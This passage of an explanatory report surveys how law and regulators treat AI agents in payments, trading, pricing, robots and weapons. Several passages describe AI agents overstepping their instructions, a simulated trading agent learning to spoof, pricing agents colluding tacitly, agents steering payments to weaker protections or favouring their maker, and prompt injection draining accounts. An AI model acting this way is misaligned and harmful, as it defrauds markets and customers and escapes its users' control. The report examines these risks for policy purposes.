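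Banks have been stricter. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab refuse to let outside agents use a customer's login. Wells Fargo allows it at the customer's own risk. According to its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, from 24 November 2026 the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer. Chase will apply similar terms from January 2027.

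These terms change less than they seem to. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, so a bank can't use its terms to deny a refund to a customer who was tricked into giving a thief her password. If she willingly gave her password to an agent, she already bears the loss under Regulation E.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) identifies this as a gap in consumer protection. It also warns that agents may route payments through new systems that cost less but offer weaker protection, such as stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency). An agent told to keep fees low would have a reason to do this, and its user might not learn about the weaker protection until a payment went wrong.

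Brokers' terms also leave customers with the risk of an agent's mistakes. If an agent buys $10,000 of the wrong company's shares and they fall, the US scheme that protects brokerage customers won't cover the loss, because it only replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails. Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. That could help the customer prove the error, but it wouldn't change who bears the risk under the terms.

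Some officials want AI companies to pay more of these losses. A New York enforcement attorney said providers should bear the loss if their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has opposed liability exemptions for AI labs. Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to take a position when a senator asked her about a rogue agent's transfer, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

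The case for making providers pay is that they can improve the agent and spread the cost. If one payment in 10,000 went wrong and each error lost $10,000, a provider could cover the losses by charging $1 per payment. But customers would have less reason to check whom they were paying, so errors might become more common.

### Trading rules written for firms

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule in 2010, a few months after the flash crash. Before sending orders to an exchange, a broker with direct access must block any that exceed set credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, so it can't rely on a customer's software. The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, which paid $12 million to settle it.

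The rule covers customers' orders, whether a person or an agent placed them. But the duty falls on the firm that sends the order to the exchange, which may be a wholesale trading firm rather than the customer's broker. The checks mainly protect brokers and the market, so an order for $10,000 of the wrong company's shares will pass if the customer has the money and the price is normal.

The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a set of technical standards under MiFID II, its main law on investment firms. A firm that trades by algorithm must do the following:

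- test its algorithms before using them and reassess them every year
- limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages sent
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem
- have a kill function that cancels all its open orders

An agent that decides when to buy and how much would fit the EU's definition of algorithmic trading, which covers orders whose details a computer sets with little or no human involvement. But the duties for algorithmic trading apply mainly to investment firms, so a private customer doesn't have to test her agent or monitor it in real time. Her broker must control her trading if it gives her direct electronic access to an exchange, but an ordinary online account usually doesn't count as direct access.

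This division made sense when only firms could afford trading algorithms. It is harder to defend when a broker invites millions of customers to connect agents, or supplies the agents itself. FINRA's rules apply to brokers whatever technology they use, but their drafters weren't thinking of customers' outside agents. In June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC whether a broker's obligations still apply when a third party's AI places the trade. Finder had found no public reply from the SEC.

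### When nobody intended it

Under US law, spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order. A human trader's messages may reveal that intent, but Byrd's simulated agent left no messages. If a firm didn't know that its agent had learned to spoof, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone intended it.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is better suited to agents. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply or demand, so a regulator can judge an agent's orders by their effect. A trader may defend the orders by showing a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice.

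Cartel law is similarly hard to apply when agents raise prices without a clear agreement. The Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law requires an agreement or a concerted practice. The vending machine agents' emails would be evidence of an agreement, but the GPT-4 pricing agents left no such evidence. Courts generally allow a seller to watch a rival's price and match it, even if both end up charging more.

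A California law that took effect in January 2026 bans using a pricing algorithm shared by several businesses as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. Two shops with separate agents could still end up charging a high price without breaking this law.

One proposed answer is to treat whatever an agent does as an act of the company that deploys it. Data protection authorities already do something like this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which the tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked people from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection authority rejected this defence because the tax authority had chosen to deploy the system and use its results.

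A United Nations model law takes a similar approach to automated contracts, but makes an exception if the other party knew or should have realised that the system was behaving in an unintended way. The vending machine customer who asked to buy $50,000 of credit for $1,000 would have had difficulty relying on that contract.

Treating the company as the actor makes it responsible for placing and cancelling the orders, but a US prosecutor must still show that someone meant to cancel them.

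Strict liability makes a company pay for harm its AI agent causes, whether or not anyone intended the harm or was careless. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm to other traders, and that spending $20,000 a year on monitoring would cut this to 1%. Monitoring would prevent an average of $40,000 of harm a year. Strict liability gives the company a financial reason to buy it, which the company would lack if it had to pay only for intended harm.

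This would work better for spoofing than for tacit collusion. In a collusion case, a court would have to decide what price competition would have produced. A shop could also become liable for matching a rival's price, which shops do all the time for innocent reasons.

A duty to monitor is milder, because the company pays only if it fails to test, record and review what its agent does. Reed and colleagues point out that current rules give companies a reason not to monitor carefully, because monitoring produces evidence that they knew about a problem, while a company that hardly looks can claim ignorance. A monitoring duty would therefore need a penalty for missing records, or the most careful companies would be the easiest to punish.

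Holding only the deployer responsible also has drawbacks. The developer knows more about the model's weaknesses and the deployer knows how it will use the model, but commercial secrecy often keeps them from sharing this information. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but consider what developers and others in the supply chain contributed to the risk. That is fairer, but a victim might face several companies blaming one another.

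### Robots, high-risk AI and weapons

People injured by a robot will soon have a stronger claim in the EU than people whose agent loses money. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software as well as hardware. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must generally show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as the $10,000 payment.

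The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. If a machine learns and acts autonomously, its control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person in the robot's path, an outside body must assess that part. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the safety function simple and separate from the AI that plans the work.

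The AI Act adds duties for uses of AI it classes as high-risk. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Organisations using a high-risk system must have competent people oversee it, keep logs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it may be dangerous. Reed and colleagues describe most of these as duties of care, which require a company to monitor the system but not to guarantee that it does no harm. Ordinary shopping and trading agents aren't on the high-risk list, so these duties mostly don't apply to them.

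The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the US, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. If an autonomous weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop the attack or request further input from an operator.

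Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this in an urgent case. The review isn't required for a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected. A drone carrying such a weapon must not choose a new target if it loses its communications link. The Archer drone, as its maker Neros describes it, seems to be exempt. A drone that identifies its own target from a commander's general description might not be.

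The directive binds only the US military. In September 2026, governments agreed a non-binding international text on autonomous weapons. It falls short of the treaty the UN Secretary-General had called for by 2026, which would ban weapons that work without human control and can't comply with the law of war. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it didn't prevent the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

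### What financial supervisors have issued

Financial supervisors have mostly applied existing rules to agents and added guidance.

| Where | What supervisors have done | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The Financial Conduct Authority holds firms and their senior managers responsible for outcomes, and its 2026 Mills Review examined AI in retail finance | Who is responsible when nobody had meaningful control |
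| US | FINRA's 2026 report told brokers to supervise and govern AI agents, and state bank supervisors released a framework for examiners | Who pays when a customer's own agent makes a mistake |
| Singapore | The central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that include agents, and another agency published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026 | How far voluntary advice changes what firms do |
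| International | The Financial Stability Board published sound practices for adopting AI | Each country decides whether to make them binding |

The UK's regulator had suggested that a firm couldn't excuse a bad outcome by blaming an autonomous AI, but the Mills Review left the question to future reform of liability rules. Reed and colleagues expect the UK to designate major AI providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring them partly under financial supervision. They argue that firms using AI can't manage risks that arise inside a supplier's model.

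In the US, Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) lists the framework for state examiners among September's developments. The Dallas Fed mentions the Financial Stability Board's report and new Federal Reserve resources on AI and cybersecurity. It tells bankers to combine innovation with controls, testing and accountability.

Most of this guidance addresses banks and brokers that use AI themselves. A customer who uses her own agent isn't a regulated firm, and it is often unclear whether financial regulators have authority over the company that made the agent, so guidance for banks can't fully cover these cases.

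Even at banks, supervision may have to become more continuous. Kurshan and colleagues argue that a one-time validation can't establish how an agent will behave later, since its behaviour changes with its surroundings. An attacker who took over the regulator's monitors in their proposal would gain a view of the whole market, so Kurshan and colleagues would decentralise the system.

### Proposals for identity, reporting, insurance and licences

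In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer. Several proposals would make it easier to find out which agent acted. Two US banking groups have proposed a voluntary "nutrition label" for agents, with guides to help banks determine which agent is acting, what it may do and what records it leaves (FindKnowDo, *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*). Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let companies know when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

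A label can't show that an agent understood its instructions. It could also help companies exclude competitors. Amazon already blocks Muse, Meta's personal assistant, and a reliable label would let any shop or bank turn away a rival's agent while admitting its own. A rule that required labels would therefore need to limit a company's grounds for refusing an agent.

Incident reporting would help most with errors that look rare to each company but are common across the market. If one model misreads the same kind of invoice at fifty banks, each bank may see only one odd payment. But reporting takes staff time and could reveal security weaknesses, and companies fear that their reports will become evidence in court. Lawmakers could protect prompt reports from being used against the company, but victims would then lose some of the evidence they need.

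Insurance would spread losses and could reward safer agents with lower premiums. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance per year of losing $10,000. It expects to pay $1 million a year, or $10 per agent. If the agents fail independently, the total will be between about $0.8 million and $1.2 million in 19 years out of 20. If they all run on the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average yearly payout is the same, but an insurer that charged $10 per agent would go bankrupt in the bad year.

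Insurers also have little experience to base prices on. An October 2026 article on Mondaq advises companies to check whether their cyber and crime policies would cover a payment that an agent initiated. Making insurance compulsory before insurers can price it might keep smaller companies out.

Licensing would go further by requiring approval before a company could offer agents that move money. A regulator could demand spending limits, tests against prompt injection and an off switch that works. But much of the cost would be the same for companies of any size. If approval costs $2 million, a provider with a million customers pays $2 per customer, while one with 10,000 customers pays $200. Licensing would also do little about people who download an open model and run an agent on their own computers.

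Mark Bartholomew, a law professor, suggests a lighter set of rules in a podcast covered by National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?*. He discusses independent audits, labels, an off switch and protection against agents that favour their maker's interests. He would also let customers move their data to another provider, which addresses the danger of a few technology companies deciding which banks and shops people use. Regular reviews or expiry dates would let lawmakers drop rules that turned out badly.

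Banks have proposed the simplest rule, which is to block outside agents for now. The Bank Policy Institute argues that a successful prompt injection could empty an account and that models don't yet resist these attacks well enough. The argument is serious, especially since the law may leave the customer with the loss.

But banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, or $10 a year on $10,000. An agent could move that money to an alternative paying 3.3% to 5%, or $330 to $500 a year. National Law Review cites one estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. Most of that money would presumably go to their customers.

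David Sacks of the White House thinks banks should support agents that their customers authorise. CBS News reports that he would let banks limit these agents to read-only access. This would stop an agent from sending $10,000 to the wrong company, but also from moving savings to a better account. A separate login for agents, with a spending limit and a list of approved recipients, would let them move savings with less risk.

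US rules on open banking could require something like this, but their future is uncertain. The CFPB's 2024 rule would have made banks share account data with services that customers authorise, and barred them from charging for it. A federal court blocked the rule's enforcement, and in August 2026 the CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review. The agency still has to decide whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative.
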